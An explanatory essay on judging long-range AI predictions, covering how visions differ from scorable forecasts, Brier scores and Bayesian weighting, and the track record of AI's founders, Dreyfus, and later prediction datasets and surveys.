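# How much weight long-range visions from prominent AI researchers deserve

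## What a vision claims and how it can be scored

Long-range visions of artificial intelligence (AI) describe how the technology and the society around it will develop over years or decades, mostly in words and usually without probabilities. Researchers have written them since the field began. Today they appear as essays, talks and interviews, often by the heads of companies that build AI, and other people act on them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and make regulation look urgent, which may speed up development. Pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment or making people complacent.

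A forecast is narrower than a vision. It is a claim about the future precise enough to mark right or wrong by a stated date, ideally with a probability. "AI will transform medicine" is too vague to be a forecast and belongs in a vision, whereas "there is a 70% chance that death rates from cancer will halve by 2040" can be scored. A scenario is a vision written as a dated sequence of events, which its author offers as one possible course among several. Only forecasts can give their author a track record, and most of what prominent researchers publish is vision, so anyone deciding how far to believe a vision has to start by looking for the forecasts in it.

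### The claims inside one essay

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, published a manifesto titled *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "probably only a few short years away". By AGI he means a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has", and he expects it to have an impact of "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed".

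Those few words contain a date, a capability and an effect on society. Further down, Hassabis adds a mechanism, in which commercial and geopolitical rivalry drives progress and the advances now outpace anyone's understanding of the technology. He also recommends that the United States set up a standards body, modeled on the industry-funded regulator that polices Wall Street, to test the most advanced models before release. These claims need to be assessed in very different ways.

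Hassabis's phrase "a few short years" sets no deadline. Three years would end in July 2029 and five in July 2031, and even seven would not stretch the phrase very far. "Probably" could mean anything from 51% to 95%. He also writes that nobody knows for sure what will happen, which is honest but means that hardly any outcome could count against him.

The word "all" sets a strict standard for the capability, because one remaining gap is enough for a judge to answer "not yet". But Hassabis names no test, and AGI has several definitions. Sarma and colleagues list systems that do most economically valuable work, systems that match a well-educated adult across the main domains of cognition, and systems that pursue complex goals on their own, among others. Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for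 machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was more specific about capability in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, would work on its own for hours, days or weeks, and could run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A judge could check most of his list item by item, though people would disagree about whether an AI could write "extremely good novels", which is also on the list. He committed to much less on timing. He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer, which no event can refute. He called the essay's contents guesses and hoped they would catch the flavour of the future even if most details turned out wrong, but nobody has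 a way to score whether they do.

The effect on society is also hard to score because "ten times" doesn't specify what is being measured. Output, growth and life expectancy all changed in the Industrial Revolution, but on different schedules. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that visions tend to combine. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people use it in ordinary products and work. Finally, it affects productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster than wiring, so the lag may be much shorter this time, but the stages still have to be predicted separately. For example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs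 until 2045 can both be right.

Claims about society can be scored if they have a measurable target. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's impact on work, proposes competitions in which teams use the same data to forecast wages, adoption rates or employment by occupation, and organisers score the forecasts as the figures come in.

Recommendations often come with forecasts, but they are neither true nor false themselves, and a listener can agree with one while doubting every forecast around it. In the interview behind Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that within 18 months dangerous cyber capabilities, and more serious biological and nuclear threats, could be in open-source models beyond any government's control. That window closes in January 2028. His claim would be a usable forecast if he replaced "could" with a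 probability and defined what counts as a threat. Even then, if governments heed the warning and so prevent the threats, a scorer will mark him wrong. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Gordon Moore came to regard his own law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, as close to a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every manufacturer feared falling behind it.

### Which claims a judge can resolve

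Resolving a forecast means judging it true or false by a rule fixed in advance. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) define a prediction as any statement about future AI that events could prove wrong. They sort predictions into four types, then apply the scheme to five famous cases. The types differ in whether and when their predictions can be resolved.

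| Type | Example | When a judge can resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 | On the stated date, if the milestone has a clear test |
| Scenarios | If someone builds human-level AI that is cheap and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow | Only if the condition comes about |
| Plans | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce AI | Only if someone carries out the plan |
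| Issues and metastatements | Nobody can build AI without a new understanding of epistemology | A counterexample refutes it; no date confirms it |

"Scenario" here means a conditional claim, of the form "if X, then Y". Most recent writing on AI uses the word for a story with dated events, so "conditional claim" is the clearer term.

It is easy to miss the condition in a conditional claim. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that if the exponential progress of the past decade continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the sentence in full, including the aside that continued progress "is not certain". Amodei is confident only about what will follow if progress continues. A reader who gives continued progress a 60% chance, and the predicted result a 90% chance if it does continue, should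 put the overall chance at 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, plus the chance that AI gets there some other way. Someone who remembers only "cannot possibly" will arrive at a much higher figure. If progress stalls, the condition fails, and the claim should be thrown out rather than scored as wrong.

Hassabis's date is a timeline, and his standards body is a plan that includes a prediction that such a body would keep the worst risks under control. His remark that advances outpace understanding belongs in the last row. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a patient reader can usually extract something testable even from claims of this kind, which sound untestable. For example, the philosopher John Lucas used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that machines could never equal minds. That conclusion puts no limit on what a machine might do, but the intuition behind it suggests a weaker, testable claim that advanced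 AI systems will have trouble with self-reference.

Anyone turning a vision into a testable claim has to look for the most reasonable version, without making it so strict that it must fail because they dislike it, or so loose that it cannot fail because they like it. The original author may reject the result, and the testable claim usually rules out far fewer futures than the original seemed to. A testable version of Hassabis's vision might be "70% that by July 2031 one AI system will match a typical adult on every part of an agreed set of cognitive tests." Hassabis did not specify the probability, the year, the comparison with a typical adult or the tests.

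### Scoring forecasts that carry probabilities

Counting how many forecasts came true treats someone who said 55% the same as someone who said 99%, and that difference in confidence is most of what a listener needs to know. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 70% likely, about 70% of them come true.

Meteorologists were the first to work out how to score forecasts, because they learn the outcome every day. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) examines 85 forecasts of rain. Rain fell 7% of the time when the forecast chance was under 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. So the forecasts were informative, but those at the top of the scale were badly overconfident.

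The score that carries Brier's name puts a forecaster's whole record into one number. For each question, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *x*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all *n* questions:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p* − *x*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version also added the squared error for the event not happening, so its scores for yes-or-no questions run from 0 to 2, double the modern ones.) Suppose two forecasters answer the same five questions, and one of them gives only probabilities of 0% or 100%.

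| Question | Did it happen? | Bold forecaster | Squared error | Cautious forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 0 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 0 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 3 | No | 100% | 1 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 4 | No | 0% | 0 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 5 | No | 0% | 0 | 20% | 0.04 |
| **Average** | | | **0.20** | | **0.124** |

Both forecasters were on the right side of 50% on four of the five questions and missed the same one, so counting hits ranks them equally. The Brier score, where lower is better, favors the cautious forecaster because a miss at full confidence adds a full point before averaging. If the bold forecaster gave only certainties, they could miss at most one question in nine and still beat the cautious forecaster's 0.124.

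The score is also what statisticians call proper, meaning that forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 100% raises it to 0.30, and saying 50% raises it to 0.25. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he hopes to beat the scoring system by writing down only zeros and ones.

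A score still means little on its own. In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Someone who knew only that it rains 30% of the time, and forecast 30% every time, would have scored 0.42. That 30% is a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened or similar claims have come true. Skill is the difference between a forecaster's score and the score from always forecasting the base rate.

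Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A good forecaster must also give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls this second quality "resolution" in its instructions to the AI models, which list it and calibration as components of the Brier score. This use of the term is unrelated to resolving a question.

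The formula cannot yet be applied to forecasts of AGI itself. No AGI forecast has resolved, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so nobody has a calibration record on it, and good calibration on next year's test results does not guarantee good calibration over a decade. However, the smaller claims that the same people made along the way can be scored.

### How far a statement should move a listener

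The weight of a prediction is how far it should move a listener's probability that it is true. To calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the listener needs to know how likely the speaker was to make the prediction if it is true and how likely if it is false.

Say a listener gives 20% to some claim about AI in 2035. A researcher then predicts it. The listener thinks she would make such a prediction 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Now imagine a hundred claims like this one. Twenty are true, and she predicts 16 of them. Eighty are false, and she predicts 32 of those. She has made 48 predictions, 16 of them correct, so the listener should move to 16/48, about 33%. As a formula:

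(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 ≈ 0.33

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The listener starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The researcher is twice as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, so the odds double to 1 to 2, which is 33% again. Her statement changes the listener's estimate only through that ratio of two, and the ratio would have to be four to move the listener from 20% to an even chance. The result also depends on the starting point, so a listener who began at 1% would end at about 2%.

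A speaker who always predicts the same thing gives the listener no evidence. He makes the prediction 100% of the time whether it is true or false, so the ratio is one, the odds stay at 1 to 4, and the listener stays at 20%. His eminence doesn't change this, and neither do good-sounding reasons, which may deserve weight but could have come from anyone. A high hit rate doesn't make him informative either. If progress continues nine years out of ten, someone who predicts every January that it will continue is right 90% of the time, but listeners learn nothing from him unless he changes his prediction.

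Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. Over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts, non-experts and people whose dates had already passed all showed the same tendency. Another prediction of "about twenty years" from such a group is therefore very weak evidence. Sarma and colleagues caution that the dataset is small, and they report that surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved to earlier dates over the past five years. If forecasters had simply kept saying "twenty years from now", their dates would have moved later, so this shift deserves more weight than the repeated twenty-year prediction.

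Several researchers' views count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Two researchers who each have a likelihood ratio of two, and who reached their views separately, would raise a listener's odds from 1:4 to 1:1. If the second is repeating the first, the odds should rise only to 1:2, a probability of 33%. People at the leading AI companies share social circles and incentives, and Sarma and colleagues warn that their errors may be correlated too.

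In practice the listener doesn't have the 80% and 40% figures, so the ratio has to come from the record of past predictions. Suppose claims of a certain kind come true one time in five, but one time in three when a particular speaker makes them. Her predictions shift the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, so her ratio is two. Fame is a poor substitute for that calculation. For predictions from outside the field, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett had written the text instead, and checking whether it still seems as convincing.

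### The choices that decide a score

The people who compile a record, though, largely determine its result through a few decisions they make before anyone looks at the outcomes.

A vision's score depends partly on who picks the claims, since authors tend to remember their successes and critics their failures. Reviews that the futurist Ray Kurzweil commissioned of his predictions for 2009 credited him with 102 out of 108, while volunteers recruited by Armstrong and colleagues judged 42% true or weakly true. The remedy is to fix the list of claims before anyone can know the outcome. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) proposes also fixing the date, the pool of candidates, the rule for judging and the comparison with chance, then sealing the predictions with a cryptographic fingerprint so that nobody can edit them unnoticed. The list also has a fixed length, because a forecaster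 who can keep adding predictions will eventually include a success. A long essay full of predictions is likely to include one for the same reason.

An author's success rate depends on how the scorer treats vague claims. Suppose a scorer finds 20 claims in an essay, of which 6 came true, 8 failed and 6 are too vague to judge. The success rate is 30% if the scorer counts vague claims as failures, 43% if the scorer drops them, and 60% if the scorer counts them as successes. All three rules have defenders, but dropping vague claims rewards an author for being precise only when sure. A scorer who reports the share of vague claims alongside the success rate at least lets readers see how much of the record could not be judged.

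A prediction for 2009 that comes true in 2011 was wrong as a forecast but may still have been valuable to anyone making plans. The volunteers who judged Kurzweil's predictions allowed him those two years. Any such allowance should be fixed beforehand and kept in proportion to the horizon, since almost every prediction of progress comes true eventually. How early or late a single claim is can also depend on how timing is measured. Gracia tested a program that flags growing topics in medical research, and it spotted a new hepatitis C drug 7 to 29 months before the drug was approved, depending on which of four reference points he used. A cleaner method, which *Position* recommends for work forecasts, is to score repeatedly over time and at several horizons, so that being two years late is penalized less than being twenty years late.

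The choice of baseline can matter more than all of these. The program listed twenty topics a year for six years, and 85 of those 120 topics succeeded, meaning that their literature at least tripled within three years and reached 100 papers a year. Random picks from every topic in the database would have produced 1.8 successes, which makes the program look 47 times better than chance, but random picks from its own pool of eligible candidates would have produced 26.7, which makes it about three times better. Gracia uses the tougher comparison. He also notes that he developed the program already knowing these outcomes, so its real test will come when sealed lists fall due in 2029 and 2030.

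For a vision of AI, the same choice is which earlier claims to use for the base rate. Below *AI prediction case study 1*, a forum post that reproduces part of the 2014 paper, a commenter objected that the proposal for the field's founding workshop was more like a project estimate, with a staff and a schedule, and should be compared with other ambitious projects, such as Japan's failed Fifth Generation computer programme. The same prediction can look brave or foolish depending on the comparisons chosen. If nine in ten specialists expected an advance, someone who predicted it has shown that she follows her field, and a listener who had already heard the others predict it has little reason to change their mind.

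A comparison with chance also has to account for how many people tried. Gracia shuffled the outcomes at random 20,000 times and each time kept whichever of his many candidate methods did best. An ordinary random draw yields about 27 successes, but the luckiest method in those shuffles reached 47 without any skill. Researchers make hundreds of predictions, and the researchers whom journalists later call prescient are selected in a similar way. This is a selection effect, because the predictions people remember are not a representative sample of the predictions forecasters made. Someone who knows a forecaster for one famous success should ask to see the failures before giving the next prediction any weight.

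## The founders' promises, 1956 to 1970

The founders of AI gave dates for many of their boldest predictions, and all of those dates have passed. They also knew more about the subject than anyone else at the time, so their record is a fair test of how much weight expertise deserves.

### The claims and their deadlines

In August 1955 four researchers proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and their proposal gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy was a mathematician, Marvin Minsky had built a machine that imitated learning in nerve cells, Nathaniel Rochester had helped design IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon had founded information theory. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature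 of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought ten well-chosen scientists could make "a significant advance" in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves.

That promised less than it may seem to. The conjecture has no date and "significant" has no test, so it would be hard to show that either one was wrong. It is easier to fault their claim that the major obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity, but our inability to write programs" that used it fully. The 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, anyone who expected AI from such a machine was assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted.

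Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems, were much more specific. Simon presented their predictions at a banquet for operations researchers on 14 November 1957, and they published them in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

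Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the evidence Simon offered. He admitted that successful programs were "still very few". One could distinguish the letter O from the letter A, one designed small electric motors, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several handled "the rudiments of chess". From these he also drew an undated vision of machines that would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

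Three more promises followed in the 1960s, quoted here from the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work a man can do". The same year I. J. Good, a mathematician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker, thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, by which he meant one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. In 1967 Minsky wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The catalogue leaves out predictions that came true, so it is useful for checking wording and deadlines but not for calculating anyone's success rate.

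The boldest promise has the weakest source, a *Life* magazine feature about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) reported that Minsky said in conversation, "with quiet certitude", that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist "in from three to eight years". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight.

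Minsky reportedly complained later that Darrach had misquoted him. Darrach was not a careful witness. He calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes getting gooseflesh when he "realized" that the robot was thinking the same thing he was. The quotation therefore deserves less weight than anything Minsky published himself. But Darrach also put the timetable to other AI researchers. Many found it somewhat wishful, though he reported that "give us 15 years", which would have meant 1985, was a common remark.

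| Claim | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and colleagues, 1955: a significant advance on at least one problem of intelligence | Summer 1956 | Too vague to mark |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Missed; IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed; true by 2026 at the latest |
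| Simon and Newell, 1957: critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Too vague to mark |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most theories in psychology are programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Missed; still not true of most theories |
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed; not yet true |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | End of 2000 | Missed; not yet true |
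| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | About 1997, if a generation is thirty years | Missed; whether it is true now depends on "substantially" |
| Minsky as quoted by Darrach, 1970: a machine with average human general intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed; AI can now discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but no machine does everything on the list |

### Wrong about the date or wrong about the possibility

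Seven of the nine claims missed their deadlines and the other two cannot be scored, so the founders had no clear success as forecasters. They were much better at judging what was possible. Simon and Newell were right that digital computers could become chess champion and produce an important new theorem, but the chess title took about forty years instead of ten. The theorem took almost seventy if a judge counts AI's mathematical results of 2026 as the first success, though a lenient judge could choose an earlier and lesser result.

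The claims about general intelligence are still open. A missed deadline shows that the forecaster misjudged the speed of progress, but not that the goal is impossible, and Hassabis was still placing AGI a few years ahead in July 2026. Minsky's warnings from 1970 are also still open. Darrach quotes him as saying that once computers got control, "we might never get it back". That claim is conditional, so the absence of such computers in 1978 doesn't count against it.

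Good is the only founder in the table who offered anything like a probability, but his phrase could mean anything from 51% upwards, so we can't tell how badly he did. If he meant 51%, his miss scores 0.26 on the Brier scale, hardly worse than the 0.25 he would get by answering 50% to every question. If he meant 95%, it scores 0.90.

In September 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask for the source of the chess prediction. Their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), covers only the predictions made at the banquet. Simon called all four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He did not mention the ten-year limit. The chess prediction came true, but thirty years late. A patient research funder could have used it in 1957, but anyone planning for 1967 would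 have done better to ignore it.

The founders still deserve some credit for being right eventually, because informed critics denied that digital computers would ever get so far.

### Why the dates failed

The founders saw programs succeed on small problems and assumed that large ones would soon follow. But for many problems, the work needed to find a solution grows much faster than the problem's size. Suppose a program takes one second to solve a puzzle by trying every combination of ten yes-or-no choices. Ten choices have 1,024 combinations and forty have about a trillion, so the program would need 34 years to solve a puzzle with forty choices. Even if computers doubled in speed every two years, it would be sixty years before one could solve the larger puzzle in a second.

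McCarthy and colleagues knew that trying every answer was inefficient. To avoid this, Simon and Newell's programs used heuristics, rules of thumb for searching only where a solution is likely to be. These worked impressively within narrow limits. Darrach describes a program that was given a banker's criteria for choosing stocks and picked the same stock as the banker in 21 of 25 cases. But a rule of thumb for stocks is no help with chess or English, so each new subject needed its own rules.

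Newell spent much of his later career on this difficulty. After the first programs, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997), he worked increasingly on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept them from growing into a general theory of the mind. Theorists also found reasons to think some of the difficulty was permanent. The timeline in *Intelligence is not Artificial* includes Richard Karp's 1972 work on a large family of problems that can probably be solved only in exponential time, meaning that the computation required multiplies with each added element, as in the puzzle above.

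The founders also misjudged which tasks were hard. Computers could already do calculations that only very clever people could manage, so it was natural to suppose that understanding a sentence, which any child can do, would be easier. But tasks that people find hard, such as formal reasoning, can need little computation, while seeing and moving need an enormous amount, an observation roboticists later named Moravec's paradox. The mistake was already visible in 1970, near the end of Darrach's article. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert were trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and Papert said it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch.

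Armstrong and colleagues put part of the blame on vocabulary. The Dartmouth group understood words like "abstraction" informally and could capture some of that understanding in a formal model, so they assumed they could capture the rest. For example, McCarthy and colleagues suggested that creative thinking might be competent thinking plus some controlled randomness. They called this idea "clearly incomplete", but it made creativity sound like a component that someone could add later.

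People who knew the subject were sometimes harder to impress than people who knew computers. A chess expert quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* recalled that he had read the articles about the program behind the chess prediction and laughed "because I knew too much about chess". His reaction was good evidence about what chess programs would be able to do by 1967, but not about what they would be able to do by 1997.

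Predicted dates for inventions like AI also deserve distrust for a more general reason, which is that it is hard to know when new ideas will come. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that need only hard work from goals that need new ideas. Managers can often estimate how long the first kind will take, at least for projects that other people are running. As an example of the second kind, Armstrong and colleagues give the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and ask how anyone would predict when it would be solved. (It was proved in November 2026, with the help of AI.) The founders treated AI as mostly a matter of hard work, but it needed new ideas, and they couldn't say what those ideas were or when they would come.

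A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1* suspected a more ordinary cause, that project planners tend to fit their estimates to the time and money available when they should start from the size of the task and its risks. The estimate of two months and ten men looks as if it was made that way.

### Hubert Dreyfus's objection

The best-known critic of these promises was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Minsky also taught. Dreyfus spent the summer of 1965 at RAND and wrote *Alchemy and AI*, which compared AI research to the attempt to turn base metal into gold. AI researchers were furious. Simon called the paper garbage, and Dreyfus recalled that his colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me".

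Along with the insults, Dreyfus made an argument about how people think. AI programs of the time manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, but he held that most human skill doesn't work that way. A good chess player sees at once which part of the board matters, and a listener knows from context which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended. In his view, neither consults a rule, and both rely on a background of experience that nobody has written down. If so, adding more rules would never produce general intelligence, however well the first programs did. He later compared the approach to "tree climbing with one's eyes on the moon", because a climber gets closer to the moon at first but can't reach it that way.

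Dreyfus also argued that early success in AI tended to be followed by lofty claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would end the same way. An official report in 1966 led to cuts in American funding for machine translation, and the Lighthill report was similarly damaging in Britain in 1973. Dreyfus was also right that ambiguity and context would defeat the programs of his day, and that decent computer chess was still some way off. The systems that eventually coped with language were neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and this fits his diagnosis well.

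But he also claimed too much. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for digital computers. He said "nothing directly" could be done towards building intelligent machines, and he thought researchers would eventually have to consider machines that weren't digital. Neural networks run on digital computers, so this part of his case has failed. Computers have since learned to translate and to beat the best human players at chess. Dreyfus himself lost a game to Mac Hack, an MIT chess program, and complained that he had never said a computer couldn't play chess. In 2007 he declared, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up," although researchers had given up only on the programs he attacked in 1965, not on AI as a whole.

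Armstrong and colleagues find the Dartmouth proposal "surprisingly good" for its time. The Dartmouth researchers had built working machines and learned from experience what computers could do. They divided the problem into sensible parts, and their main fault was that they didn't qualify their predictions enough. Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in computing and a hostile tone, and people in 1965 had good reason to doubt him. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth predictions should, by every reasonable measure, have been much more reliable than Dreyfus's, but Dreyfus's turned out to be much more reliable.

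Part of that verdict is out of date. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had completed any of the Dartmouth tasks, but machines have since learned to use language. The comparison is also a little unfair to the Dartmouth group, because Dreyfus had ten more years of results to draw on, and Simon and Newell's predictions had only two years left to run when he wrote. The case doesn't show that outsiders in general deserve more weight, since Armstrong and colleagues warn that most outsiders' predictions are wrong.

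Some readers doubted that Dreyfus deserved any credit. In the discussion below *AI prediction case study 2*, a forum version of the Dreyfus chapter, one commenter called him "a professional naysayer" and compared him to a stopped clock. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had been right in 1965 "for the right reasons". Dreyfus's "no" carried little weight if he said no to everything, but his reasons were worth more because anyone could test them by checking whether programs were getting better at ambiguous sentences.

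### The wider collection of dated predictions

A handful of famous failures can't show how AI predictions usually turn out. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a set of 257 predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected them for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. According to *AI timeline predictions*, a forum post about the collection, "prediction" was defined broadly enough to include the argument that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. Only 95 of the 257 gave a date for human-level AI.

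Armstrong reduced each of these predictions to one year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the middle answer from a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. The resulting dates were scattered, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. People did tend to predict AI in about twenty years, but only loosely, as almost two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the range of 16 to 25 years ahead.

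Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the theory failed.

The 2014 paper also used this collection to show that experts' predictions, non-experts' predictions and failed predictions all tended to put AI about twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 34% fell in the 16-to-25-year range, as did 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen of the 95 had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting dates.

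The comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, written for the research project AI Impacts, pointed out that the data had no column for whether a person was an expert, only one for how the person had arrived at the prediction. Exactly 62 predictions had the entry "expert authority" in that column, meaning roughly that they relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Good, Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

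Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AI within 10 to 25 years, although the numbers in each group are small. The difference may reflect what AGI researchers know, but people who think AGI is close are also more likely to choose to work on it, and the table can't separate the two explanations. The old claim that expertise makes no difference has lost its support, but these data don't show that expertise helps, because they don't show which group was more accurate.

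The similarity between the fifteen failed predictions and the other eighty is weak evidence too. A prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had already passed, so the fifteen include no recent long-range predictions.

### Whether AGI is always twenty years away

The collection is the main support for the joke that AGI is always twenty years away. Müller and Bostrom (2016) cite the collection in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* when they write that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them. But their paper also includes surveys that don't fit this pattern.

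In 2006, 123 participants at a Dartmouth conference for the workshop's fiftieth anniversary answered a question about the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% said more than fifty years, 41% said never, and only 7% said within 25 years. If Hassabis is right about the next few years, most of them were far too pessimistic, which would show that experts can be badly wrong in either direction. Of the roughly 550 people Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013, 170 responded. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines would carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Among the most cited AI researchers, the median year was 2050.

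In 1972, in the earliest of these surveys, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how many years it would take to reach adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that nobody chose five years, 1% chose ten, 17% chose twenty, 19% chose fifty and 25% chose more than fifty, with the remaining 38% unaccounted for. Almost no one in Michie's sample, then, shared the view that Darrach had attributed to Minsky in *Life* two years earlier.

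The median answer among the respondents the figures cover was fifty years, or 2022. That was also too early, but by much less than 1978. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a note that experts who choose to publish predictions may hold different views from the rest of their field, and they offer only Michie's survey as evidence. If they are right, someone who followed AI through its famous researchers in 1970 would have heard dates decades earlier than the field as a whole expected.

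## Futurists scored decades later

The founders of AI each left only a few predictions with dates, but professional futurists have published hundreds, on topics from satellites to cancer drugs. Several people have since scored these predictions, and their results differ widely. A futurist who gives himself 86% can get 7% from someone else, so anyone using these scores needs to know how they were reached.

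### A think tank's list for the year 2000

Herman Kahn became known at RAND as a nuclear war strategist, and in 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book based on five years of the institute's work. They wrote that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, and most of the book describes projections they warned might be very improbable. But it also lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century.

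Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, used this list in a study of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He took the ratings from a 2002 paper by Richard Albright, who had asked eight experts from science and industry to rate every forecast independently as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

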